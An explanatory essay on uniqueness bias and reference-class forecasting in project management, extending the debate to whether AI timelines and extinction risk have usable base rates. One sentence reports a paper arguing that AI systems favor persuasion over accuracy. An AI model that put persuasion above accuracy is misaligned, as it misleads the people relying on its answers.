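# Uniqueness bias and the claim that AI has no reference class

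## Uniqueness bias and the forecasting method meant to correct it

Uniqueness bias is the tendency to see one's project or decision as more unusual than it is. Planners with this bias ignore how similar projects turned out and underestimate cost and risk. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, brought the idea into the study of large projects such as railways, dams and computer systems. He also developed reference-class forecasting, which corrects an estimate by using the distribution of outcomes in a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. Both ideas are relevant to artificial intelligence because some people hold that AI is too new to have a reference class.

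### From self-perception to projects

The idea of uniqueness bias began in social psychology. Jerry Suls and C. K. Wan reported in 1987 that people with few fears underestimated how many of their peers were equally unafraid. A year later, with G. S. Sanders, they reported the same pattern for healthy habits. Psychologists called this the false-uniqueness effect, and Goethals, Messick and Allison used the term "uniqueness bias" in the title of a 1991 book chapter.

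The term "uniqueness bias" entered project management in one line of *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014), which lists ten features of megaprojects, ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more. The fourth is that non-standard technology and designs lead planners to see their projects as singular, which keeps them from learning from other projects. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) gave the bias its own section and added a condition to the definition, that planners see their project as more singular "than it actually is". Under that definition, a planner who correctly judges a project to be without precedent has no bias, so a critic who alleges uniqueness bias must also show that comparable cases exist.

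Flyvbjerg believes that they nearly always do. *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, advises planners to treat a project as "one of those" and then work out what "those" are. A review of the book in strategy+business, *Why do large projects go over budget?*, summarizes the practical advice as finding analogous projects and talking to the people who worked on them. The fullest treatment is *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes the profession for training its members to see projects as unique. The Project Management Institute, the largest professional body in the field, defines a project as a temporary endeavor that creates a "unique" product, service or result. Its British counterpart used the same word until 2019. *Uniqueness Bias* points out that if the definition were literally true, projects would have nothing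 in common except being unique.

### How the bias distorts a forecast

A manager who thinks nobody has ever done anything like the project at hand sees no past outcomes to compare it with. The manager therefore relies on the inside view, a forecast built from the details of the project itself. In cost engineering, this means listing the parts of the job, pricing each one and adding up the prices. The manager doesn't consider the outside view, a forecast built from the outcomes of similar past cases. This happens whether or not the project is really unique, and Flyvbjerg thinks the belief that it is unique is usually mistaken.

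An estimate built up from parts includes only what the estimator thought of, so it leaves out the "unknown unknowns". A longer list would not fix this, because a project can go wrong in too many ways. A record of finished projects avoids the need for a list because each project's final cost already includes the effects of whatever went wrong, foreseen or not.

In their 2024 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the omission pushes estimates down, though in principle it could push them either way. If the bias were only noise, they argue, planners would overestimate risk about as often as they underestimate it, and the errors would roughly cancel. Costs are also lopsided, since a project can come in at most 100 percent under budget but can go over by any amount. Still, projects overrun for many reasons, so a general pattern of overruns doesn't by itself show that uniqueness bias is the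 cause. The direct evidence linking the bias to overruns is a survey of 219 IT projects.

The best-known illustration comes from Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who, with Amos Tversky, first drew the contrast between the two views. Kahneman and several colleagues planned to write a textbook and agreed that it would take about two years, with individual guesses ranging from one and a half to two and a half. Kahneman then asked the one member of the group with long experience of such books how long they usually took. The expert could not recall any that had taken less than seven years, and added that about 40 percent of the projects were never finished. The group was alarmed for a few minutes and then carried on, because the forecast "seemed unreal". They finished the book eight years later. This is a single anecdote, and the expert's figures came from memory. It does show that having the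 relevant information is not enough, because the expert's experience played no part in the plan until Kahneman asked about it, and the group then set it aside.

Flyvbjerg attributes the feeling that a project is unlike its predecessors to localism bias, his term for mistaking what is new locally for what is new everywhere. People know their own surroundings best, so something with no precedent there seems to have none anywhere. His example is high-speed rail in California, a project he put at 50 to 100 billion dollars in 2014. California had never built such a line, but other places had built dozens, and it could have learned from their records of cost, schedule, procurement and revenue. Flyvbjerg uses the case to explain the distinction and does not measure how much money the bias cost the state.

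Localism is an honest mistake, but people may also claim uniqueness without believing in it, because something that looks new attracts support and funding more easily than something familiar. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the example of Bumble, a dating app made by former Tinder employees, which did not advertise itself as a copy of Tinder. The distinction between honest error and deliberate distortion goes back to a 2003 argument between Flyvbjerg and Kahneman in the *Harvard Business Review*. Kahneman, writing with Dan Lovallo, attributed overly favorable forecasts to optimism, while Flyvbjerg attributed them to deliberate deception in the competition for funds. They later agreed that both operate, and Flyvbjerg now expects honest error to dominate on small projects and strategic distortion on large ones, where political pressure is strongest. Better data may correct a mistaken planner,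 but when a planner is misrepresenting a project to win funding, the data mainly help whoever decides whether to pay for it.

### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg traces his method to a little-known paper that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. The planner first chooses a reference class of similar past projects with written records of their estimated and actual costs. The class should include projects that failed. From a sample of published textbooks, Kahneman's group could have learned that such projects took at least seven years, but not that about 40 percent of them were never finished.

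Next the planner obtains the distribution of outcomes in that class. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in the class. For budgets, the outcome is cost overrun, the amount by which actual cost exceeds the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) gives figures for 11,011 projects across 23 project types, seven of which appear below. The figures exclude inflation and measure overruns against the estimate used for the final decision to invest. Earlier estimates tend to be lower, so a planner who starts from a first feasibility study should expect larger overruns than these.

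| Project type | Number of projects | Mean cost overrun | Share over by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Finally, the planner places the new project in the distribution. If a road is estimated at $100 million and roads overran by 15 percent on average, the expected cost is about $115 million. One road in ten overran by more than 50 percent, so a funder who will tolerate a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the budget should set aside $150 million. This calculation uses no information about the soil, the contractor or the design. The planner can then use such details to move the project up or down within the distribution, but a planner who uses them to put the road among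 the best tenth of its class has returned to the inside view. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that people who draw on remembered cases give rare disasters too little weight, so the planner needs the whole distribution. They also warn that a starting figure makes people more confident whether or not it is informative, so a base rate can make a forecast seem more reliable than it is.

The forecast depends on the choice of class, but one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no rule determines which to use. This is the reference class problem. A computerised signalling system for a railway, for instance, is both a rail project and an IT project. Rail projects have a 27 percent chance of overrunning by more than half and an expected overrun of 39 percent. For IT projects, the chance of such an overrun is only 18 percent, but the expected overrun is 73 percent. Which class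 is riskier therefore depends on the measure used. A narrower class, of railway signalling systems only, would contain closer matches but fewer of them, and it is hard to estimate the risk of rare disasters from a handful of cases.

Flyvbjerg's examples include planners who looked at past projects but picked the wrong ones. When the MTR Corporation of Hong Kong planned the territory's first high-speed line, it started from its own good record with urban and conventional rail. High-speed rail is considerably harder to build, and the line ran well over its budget and schedule. Planners of large dams around the world likewise started from North American experience, only because North America had built its dams first, and so allowed too little for corruption, exchange rates and difficult logistics elsewhere. In both cases the better class is easy to name in hindsight. Even when forecasters agree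 on the class, the estimate can change as data are added. In 2021 Flyvbjerg gave the average overrun for roads as 24 percent, based on 869 projects, while the 2026 figure is 15 percent, based on 2,086.

### When a few projects make the average

A planner may have the right class and thousands of cases and still get an average that is of little use. IT projects are the clearest example. Their mean overrun is 73 percent, and about 18 percent of them overrun by more than half. For those 18 percent, according to a passage of *How Big Things Get Done* that strategy+business quotes, the average overrun is 447 percent. These figures determine what happened to everyone else. If *x* is the average overrun of the remaining 82 percent, then

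0.18 × 447 + 0.82 × *x* = 73,

which gives *x* ≈ −9. The great majority of IT projects, taken together, came in about 9 percent *under* budget. (With the unrounded share of 18.26 percent, the result is nearer 11 percent under.)

A hundred IT projects with estimates of $1 million each would cost $173 million in all. Eighteen of them would account for about $98 million, and the other eighty-two would cost about $910,000 each. A manager who added 73 percent to every budget would set aside far too much for most projects and far too little for the eighteen with large overruns. Hydroelectric dams have almost the same mean overrun, 75 percent, but the share that overruns by more than half is twice as large. If the other dams came in on budget on average, those large overruns would average about 200 percent, less than half the average for the eighteen IT projects.

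IT overruns, in other words, have a fat tail: extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve. Statisticians often describe such a tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a quantity *X* exceeds some value *x*, above a threshold *m*, is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α.

Here *X* is actual cost divided by estimated cost. A smaller tail parameter α means a fatter tail, so large values become rare more slowly. Doubling *x* cuts the chance that *X* exceeds it to about a sixth when α is 2.63, but only to half when α is 1.

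The mean of the cases beyond the threshold is α*m*/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. This is 1.6 times the threshold for α = 2.63 and eleven times for α = 1.1. The mean grows without limit as α approaches 1, and it is infinite at 1 or below. When α is exactly 1, projects that cost between ten and twenty times their estimate are half as common as those that cost between five and ten times, but their ratios of cost to estimate are twice as large, so the two groups add the same amount to the mean. Each further doubling of the range adds that amount again, without end.

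In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves to 23 project types and found that only IT had an α of 1 or less. At that level the underlying mean is infinite, so the sample average never settles as the sample grows, because a project extreme enough to shift it eventually turns up. The 73 percent average therefore accurately describes the 5,360 projects in the database but is a poor guide to the next 5,360. An α between 1 and 2 is less severe because the mean is finite, but the variance is still infinite and averages converge too slowly to be of much practical help. Ordinary statistics begin to work as planners expect only when α is above 2.

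The 2026 paper can make the problem seem much more widespread. It separates four highly modular project types, such as solar and wind power, from the other nineteen, and reports an α of 2.63 for the first group and 0.97 for the second. But slightly more than half of the projects in the second group are IT projects, and when project types are pooled, the type with the fattest tail produces most of the extreme values. The pooled 0.97 therefore probably reflects IT more than roads or bridges, for which the average remains usable.

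An earlier study of IT overruns, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), also found that the average overrun "does not exist", at least for one stretch of the tail. (It puts α on a different scale, on which the mean does not exist below 2.) But the infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve, which extends past every project on record. No organisation can spend without limit, and sponsors cancel some projects long before their costs reach the extremes the curve allows. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), which reviews similar findings for storm and bank losses, concedes that nobody can ever be certain that real data come from an infinite-mean model.

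The practical difficulty remains even if the true mean is finite but enormous and unknown. A planner can still use a class like this to estimate how often overruns exceed a given size, and the 18 percent figure holds whether or not a mean exists. But the planner can't reliably derive a single expected cost for a budget. Nor can they count on good and bad projects to average out across a large portfolio, because one very bad project can cost more than all the good ones save.

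## What surveys and case histories show about projects called unique

Flyvbjerg and colleagues surveyed managers of 219 IT projects, asking how unique they thought their project was, and compared the answers with how the projects had turned out. As far as they know, this was the first systematic test.

### The survey of 219 IT projects

The researchers approached 365 organisations, of which 34 (9%) had suitable records and agreed to share them. These 34 supplied data on 1,365 completed projects. The researchers then sought interviews about the 10 to 15 most recent projects at each organisation and obtained them for 219 projects. All but six of the 219 were in the private sector. Their budgets ranged from $77,000 to $4.5 billion, and they finished between 2005 and 2014. The researchers suspect that organisations with good records also manage projects better than most. If so, overruns in the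 sample are smaller than usual, but the link between overruns and perceived uniqueness could be stronger or weaker than elsewhere.

Managers rated, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project "is unique, and therefore it is difficult to compare with other projects". A one meant the project was not unique at all, and a ten meant the team, vendors and clients all saw it as one of a kind. Not every project had data for every outcome. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, and Kendall's tau measures correlation on a scale from −1 to 1.

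| Outcome | Number of projects | Link with perceived uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 167 | 5 percentage points higher per point on the scale (*p* = 0.012) |
| Extreme cost overrun (76% or more) | 167 | 1% risk at score one, 37% at score ten (*p* = 0.001) |
| Schedule overrun | 108 | Not significant (tau = 0.05, *p* = 0.52) |
| Benefits compared with forecast | 38 | Not significant (tau = 0.11, *p* = 0.42) |

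The cost result comes from a fitted line:

actual cost ÷ estimated cost = 0.89 + 0.049 × score.

At a score of one this gives 0.94, so projects whose managers saw nothing special in them came in about 6 percent under budget. At a score of ten it gives 1.38, an overrun of 38 percent. The gap is 44 percentage points (the published figure of 45 comes from rounding the slope to five points before multiplying by nine). The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.011 to 0.087, which corresponds to a gap of between 10 and 78 points.

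The figures for extreme overruns do not fit together. The printed coefficients give

risk of an extreme overrun = 1 / (1 + e^(5.24 − 0.44 × score)),

which is about 1 percent at score one but 30 percent at score ten, not 37. Rounding in the coefficients could raise that to 31 percent at most. The researchers also report that 16 percent of projects had extreme overruns. A standard logistic regression reproduces the overall share in its own data, so the predicted risks should average 16 percent. But the printed equation gives a risk that high only at scores of nine and ten, and only 23 of the 219 managers answered nine or ten. Even if the scores fell in the most favorable way, the average would stay below 12 percent. At least one of the printed numbers must therefore be wrong. The risk still rises steeply with the score on either version, but 37 percent is not a reliable figure.

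The lack of a link with schedule is hard to reconcile with the theory. A manager who ignores similar projects should misjudge time as well as money, and Kahneman's textbook was finished late. Scarce data may explain the result for benefits, as the researchers suggest, but it seems a weaker explanation for schedule, because 108 projects is a fair number and the correlation was close to zero.

### Does the belief cause the overrun?

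Managers gave their ratings after their projects had ended, when they already knew what had happened to the budget. A manager who overspent badly has a motive to say that nothing comparable existed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out statistically and that doing so would take a study that follows projects over time.

They nevertheless think that the belief leads to the overrun, partly because perceived uniqueness also went with complex processing, unknowns in the design and shifting requirements, which might have made a project feel unique before anything went wrong. But managers reported these features in the same interviews, so hindsight could have affected those answers too. Such difficulties could also make a project both feel unusual and cost more than planned, in which case the belief itself might do no harm.

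The researchers report that none of these features helped predict extreme overruns once they accounted for perceived uniqueness. Their appendix is less clear-cut. In the first model there, unknowns in the design were independently linked to extreme overruns (*p* = 0.039), but the researchers dropped that variable because the link was not "highly" significant. In the simplified model, disagreement among stakeholders was linked somewhat more strongly to extreme overruns than perceived uniqueness was, and all the predictors together explained 14 percent of the variation.

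The interviews also asked whether the organisation had compared the business case with a record of its past projects, the step that uniqueness bias is supposed to prevent. The answers could have tested the mechanism directly, but the researchers give no separate result for this question, and it is not among the five features they list as correlating with perceived uniqueness at the 1 percent level. So the survey links perceived uniqueness to overruns, but it does not show that neglect of past projects explains the link.

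In *The Uniqueness Trap*, the version published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues drop much of this caution. They write that "from a statistical perspective" the bias "was the cause of the overruns". They also present the 37 percent as the share of projects rated ten that had extreme overruns, but in the working paper it is a prediction from the fitted curve. The article includes no new evidence that would justify either change.

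### Were any of the projects really unique?

To check whether the projects had precedents, the researchers took the 59 with scores of seven or more and compared their scope and start dates with those of 6,219 other projects in a larger database. They found that each of the 59 had a similar project in the same organisation or industry. Five were regulatory compliance projects at banks that had done such work before. Of the 23 projects with scores of nine or ten, 18 replaced complex old systems, two concerned data security, two upgraded infrastructure and one digitised a company's customer support.

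One manager had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, although the company already ran the same package at nearly 1,000 other sites. When the chief information officer phoned to ask about the rating, the manager said that nobody had used the package in the Czech Republic before and that no local developers knew it. The officer told the manager to fly to headquarters and talk to the people who knew the package.

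This is the most convincing part of the study, because replacing an old computer system is plainly not one of a kind. However, the test was lenient, because one similar project was enough to rule out uniqueness, even if it was under way at the same time and so had no final cost to learn from. A single precedent is also far short of a reference class. The researchers judged similarity themselves, without a published threshold.

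They also conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, which their data cannot show. They checked only projects with high scores and judged none of them unique, so actual uniqueness did not vary and no correlation could be measured. A yes-or-no test also misses differences of degree. A project with one loose precedent may be much harder to forecast than one with a thousand close ones, and its manager could reasonably give it a higher score.

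### Apollo, text messaging and Sweden's reactors

Ordinary IT projects are an easy target. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also discuss three cases that look much more like real firsts.

For the Apollo moon landings, they cite James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s. Webb objected to people who saw the program as "so exceptional" and held that the knowledge, technology and resources for the job already existed. Earlier American and Soviet spaceflights had supplied much of the experience, which was a good reason not to design everything from scratch. NASA could use those flights to estimate how often a type of rocket failed, but it had no finished moon programs from which to estimate a likely cost or completion date. Webb also had an interest in making the program sound manageable.

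At a conference for IT leaders, a participant whose company had helped to invent text messaging proposed it as a truly unique project. A small team had built it in a few weeks, growth was slow at first, and nobody foresaw how popular it would become. Others replied that the telegraph, telephone, fax machine and early internet were precedents, and that a study of how they spread would have suggested a slow start followed by rapid growth. The group eventually agreed that texting was unusual but not unique. However, all of these precedents had succeeded. An inventor choosing a reference class in advance would also have had to include communication technologies that never caught on, and would then have forecast a small chance of enormous growth. That forecast is still useful, but it is much vaguer than the curve the group recognised in hindsight.

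The Swedish case is the only one of the three in which someone used the comparison to make a forecast. In 2004 a senior official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling the country's reactors and storing their waste. Flyvbjerg at first declined to help, because no country had carried out a planned program of this kind and there were no data. But the official had noticed that consultants put the risk of cost overrun below what Flyvbjerg had found for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways. This seemed odd, because people have built transport projects for generations and usually finish them within ten years, while decommissioning would take decades and hardly anyone had done it. The official proposed to treat the transport figures as a minimum, start collecting money on that basis, and raise the payments as experience accumulated.

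A floor requires a weaker assumption than a normal reference class. The forecaster needs to assume only that large overruns are at least as likely for reactors as for railways, not that the two are similar. That assumption is an inside-view judgment based on the length and novelty of the work. The approach can be used for other new undertakings, including AI, only where a similar assumption is defensible.

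Later data suggest that the official's ranking was right but that the floor was low. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2019) estimates a 20 percent risk of an overrun above 202 percent, based on 216 comparable projects, most of them new nuclear power plants. Rail projects, by comparison, have a 27 percent risk of an overrun above 50 percent. A fund that stayed at the transport floor could have ended up far short, so the plan to revise the payments was essential.

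Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the approach became national policy. The document they cite, Finansieringsutredningen's *Betalningsansvaret för kärnavfallet* (2004), is the final report of a government inquiry, so by itself it shows only what the inquiry proposed. But Swedish authorities did later use reference classes for this purpose. The Swedish National Debt Office's *Nuclear waste fees and collateral amounts*, which proposes fees for 2024 to 2026, has a reference-class forecast as an annex.

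Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose these cases to make a point, so the cases cannot show how often claims of uniqueness are wrong or how often distant comparisons mislead. They do show that a claim of uniqueness can fail once somebody looks for precedents, and that partial precedents may still set a limit on a forecast. The researchers also say they have asked hundreds of managers for a truly unique project and never heard a convincing answer. But almost anything resembles something else if described generally enough, and the exercise does not test whether the resemblance is close enough to help forecast the outcome.

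### How well reference-class forecasting has worked

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method. The team included Chantal Cantarelli, a former co-author of Flyvbjerg's, and Jeffrey Pinto, one of his critics. The team found substantial evidence that the method can improve cost estimates, but wrote that how well it works may still be unsettled.

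Most of the favorable results come from familiar kinds of construction. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts before the design was ready, while regression did better afterwards. In a study of 23 construction projects, reference classes beat both earned value management, which extrapolates from progress so far, and Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of possible costs. An earlier study by the same researchers found this advantage only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the one being forecast.

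Other results were mixed or negative. Iceland's road authority already forecast well enough that it had little reason to switch to reference class forecasting. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement in its estimates. For decommissioning costs at nine American nuclear plants, conventional estimates could do better at moderate confidence levels, but reference classes tended to do better for planners who wanted protection against large overruns. A study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

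Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects that an organisation has never attempted before. But the evidence is strongest where similar projects are plentiful. For fusion power plants, which nobody has built, one group of researchers recommends using other projects of similar novelty and complexity as the reference class, but there are no completed plants to check the forecast against. Cantarelli and colleagues call for more evidence that projects stay within their corrected budgets. A larger budget may lead to more spending, and planners who expect a correction can lower their first estimate to offset it.

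### Bias or error

Some researchers reject the premise that overruns come mainly from bias. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked a 2002 paper in which Flyvbjerg and two co-authors attributed underestimated costs to delusion and deception. They called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Love, Ika and Pinto argue that projects overrun because they are complex and because some events that affect them have no knowable probability, so records of past outcomes cannot capture that uncertainty. They add that estimators can be pessimistic as well as optimistic, and that the experimental evidence for optimism bias comes mostly from individuals, whereas teams estimate large projects and outsiders often check their work.

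Their main example is Edinburgh's tram line. Planners estimated that it would cost £320 million, and a forecast based on a reference class of rail projects gave it an 80 percent chance of costing no more than £400 million. The reported construction cost was £776 million. The case shows how little an 80 percent limit protects against a large overrun when a project exceeds it. A single case does not refute the forecast, since one project in five should exceed such a limit.

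Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that complexity and changes of scope are causes but not root causes. They argue that planners know such things happen and still underestimate them. They also see the 86 percent of transport projects in their data that overran as a sign of bias, because honest errors should roughly cancel out. They point out that 55 of the 58 Australian projects in a sample Love had studied overran. The critics have contrary data from Hong Kong. *The cost performance of transportation projects* (2019) covers about US$14 billion of work there for one public authority. Only 47 percent of those projects deviated from their approved budget, some above it and some below.

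A lopsided record can also arise without bias. Suppose that two projects would each cost $100 million, and that honest estimators put one at $80 million and the other at $120 million, so their errors cancel out. If the funder builds only the one that looks cheaper, the record will contain a single project with a 25 percent overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues do cite interviews in which some planners admitted knowingly giving low figures. Those admissions support deception as a cause, but they are not evidence that planners believed their projects were unique. *Bias versus error* (2023), which draws on two troubled building projects in Colorado and Paris, concludes that both bias and error are needed as explanations.

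A forecaster can use past overruns without settling this dispute, as long as whatever caused them still applies. The cause matters more to someone trying to prevent overruns. Persuading managers that their projects are not unique will save money only if their belief in uniqueness was making their estimates too low.

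## Arguments and calculations about whether AI has a reference class

Flyvbjerg developed the idea of uniqueness bias, but other people applied it to AI. Flyvbjerg's own paper on AI, *AI as artificial ignorance* (2025), argues that AI systems favor persuasion over accuracy, which has no bearing on whether AI has precedents. An entry in the online *You On AI Encyclopedia* does apply the idea to AI, saying the bias "pervades the AI discourse". In 2005, before the label existed, people were already disputing whether AI had an outside view.

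### What people use the claim of novelty to defend

People call AI unprecedented to argue that it will arrive sooner than the history of technology suggests, that it is more dangerous than earlier inventions, or that nobody can put a number on its timing or its danger. Only the first argument, if wrong, would be a mistake in the optimistic direction that Flyvbjerg describes, because someone who wrongly ignores how long earlier technologies took will expect AI too soon. Wrongly ignoring how many feared inventions proved harmless leads people to overestimate the danger, which is the opposite of the planner's mistake. A refusal to give numbers is not biased in either direction. On risk, the counterpart of the overconfident planner would be a developer who thinks its safeguards are so new that past industrial accidents have no bearing on them.

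The parallel is loose even for early arrival, because the survey of 219 IT projects linked perceived uniqueness to cost overruns but not to delays. Localism doesn't apply either, because there is no finished advanced AI program anywhere to learn from.

The direction of a possible error also doesn't show that anyone has made it. In their 2025 study of IT costs, Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested and rejected the hypothesis that IT projects were no different from other projects, and concluded that IT was "uniquely more risky". So a claim of exceptional danger can be correct. They could establish this one because they had thousands of completed IT projects to compare with other projects.

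### The argument over distant comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, claimed in 2005 that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky argued that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that Kahneman's textbook project qualified because its reference class was obvious. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) proposed a class for AI made up of events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing similar had ever happened. One could count how many of them came about and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had chosen the class with a good idea of what it would show, and asked why not use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on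 it. Hanson gave no figures for the class, so the exchange left its base rate unknown.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, developed the objection with an experiment on Japanese students. They expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which they said was usual for them. Yudkowsky compared predicting a student's next essay to drawing a ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. For AI that improves itself, people can't agree on which past cases are similar. One critic had compared it to prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly always failed. Hanson had compared it to earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the invention of agriculture, and projected an economy that doubles every one or two weeks. Yudkowsky could compare it to the origin of life, after which very little went on as before.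 He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which someone will be able to say afterwards, whatever happens, that their class was the right one.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to people who cite a base rate and then treat further argument as a sign of bias. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant the growth projection to end the discussion, and that inside and outside views differ only in degree. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to shut down debate.

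The record of reference-class forecasting partly supports each of them. The method works best where similar projects are plentiful, as Yudkowsky's barrel would suggest. But Swedish officials got a useful warning about reactor costs from railways and bridges, which are very different kinds of projects. Yudkowsky's standard is therefore too strict for someone who wants only a rough limit.

Skeptics about AI risk have a different complaint, which is that no evidence can count against the claim that AI is unprecedented. Someone who makes the claim can dismiss every precedent, assume that enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle, and give the future system whatever properties would support their argument. They can also dismiss evidence from present AI systems, because the claim is about later ones. This criticism is fair when someone says only that "AI is different", but it has less force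 when they name a mechanism. For example, AI systems carry out mental tasks directly, whereas electricity and television did not automate all mental work and nobody had a reason to think they could. The history of electricity is therefore little help in predicting whether AI will automate such work, though it may still help to predict how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

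The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use precedent for some questions about AI and reject it for others. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people are already adopting AI faster than earlier technologies and that AI that can do research could advance much faster still. Adoption data can settle the first point, but past technologies are a poor guide to the second because none of them did research.

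Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think precedent is a poor guide to the probability of human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call it "an event like no other", though they add that this is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data used. For a Greek exit from the eurozone, which forecasters debated in 2015, the reference class could have been failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

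The probability of an unprecedented event can sometimes be estimated. No asteroid has ever devastated human civilization, yet scientists can estimate the risk that one will. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because it is based on well-understood physics, and they see no comparable theory for AI.

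They argue that a forecaster's track record can't make up for the missing data, because scores can't be used to identify who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of ranking the two correctly under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

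That number is so large partly because they have the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a great deal of noise. Suppose instead that both answer the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the original example. Their scores then differ only on events with a true probability below the floor, ε = 0.01. The average difference per question is about ε²/4, and its variance is also about ε²/4. A 95 percent chance of the right ranking requires the average to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the number of questions needed is about

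1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000.

Only about 1,080 of those questions would concern events with a probability below 1 percent, and the rest would not help detect the exaggeration. A tournament made up entirely of such rare events could therefore expose it with roughly a thousand questions, which would be laborious but possible. The tournament would not answer their other objection, that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to forecasting human extinction caused by AI.

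Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore these probabilities, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that they could not reasonably reject. They do accept forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark results, since forecasters can build a track record on them. They favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader rightly commented that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor can still place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but that political principle is not evidence that the risk is low.

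### Base rates for when AI will arrive

If a manager can't find a similar project, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend breaking the project into components that have precedents. With AI, one can separate the date of its arrival from the harm it might do afterwards, and researchers have built reference classes for both.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be developed. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson treated each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as an attempt that might have succeeded, and based the estimate on the failure of all these attempts and a judgment about how hard such projects tend to be.

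If *p* is the chance of success in the first year, then after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is

1/(*n* + 1/*p*).

Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the chance of success at some point in the next *k* years:

*k*/(*n* + 1/*p* + *k* − 1).

Davidson's preferred *p* was 1/300. By the end of 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364, and the chance for the sixteen years to the end of 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Those decades of failure lowered the yearly chance by less than a fifth. The choice of *p* matters far more. Setting it at 1/1,000 gives 1.5 percent by the end of 2036, and 1/50 gives 12 percent. A uniform prior, which treats every possible yearly chance as equally likely, is equivalent to setting *p* at one half. It gives 20 percent, but it implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 91 percent chance of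 building AGI within ten years.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *p*.

| Reference class | Suggested first-year chance | Davidson's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
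| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Mathematical conjectures have the best data of any class, but Davidson thinks they resemble AGI the least. The class Davidson considers most relevant relies on eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson acknowledges that a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and the cautious estimate is meant to correct for this. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak.

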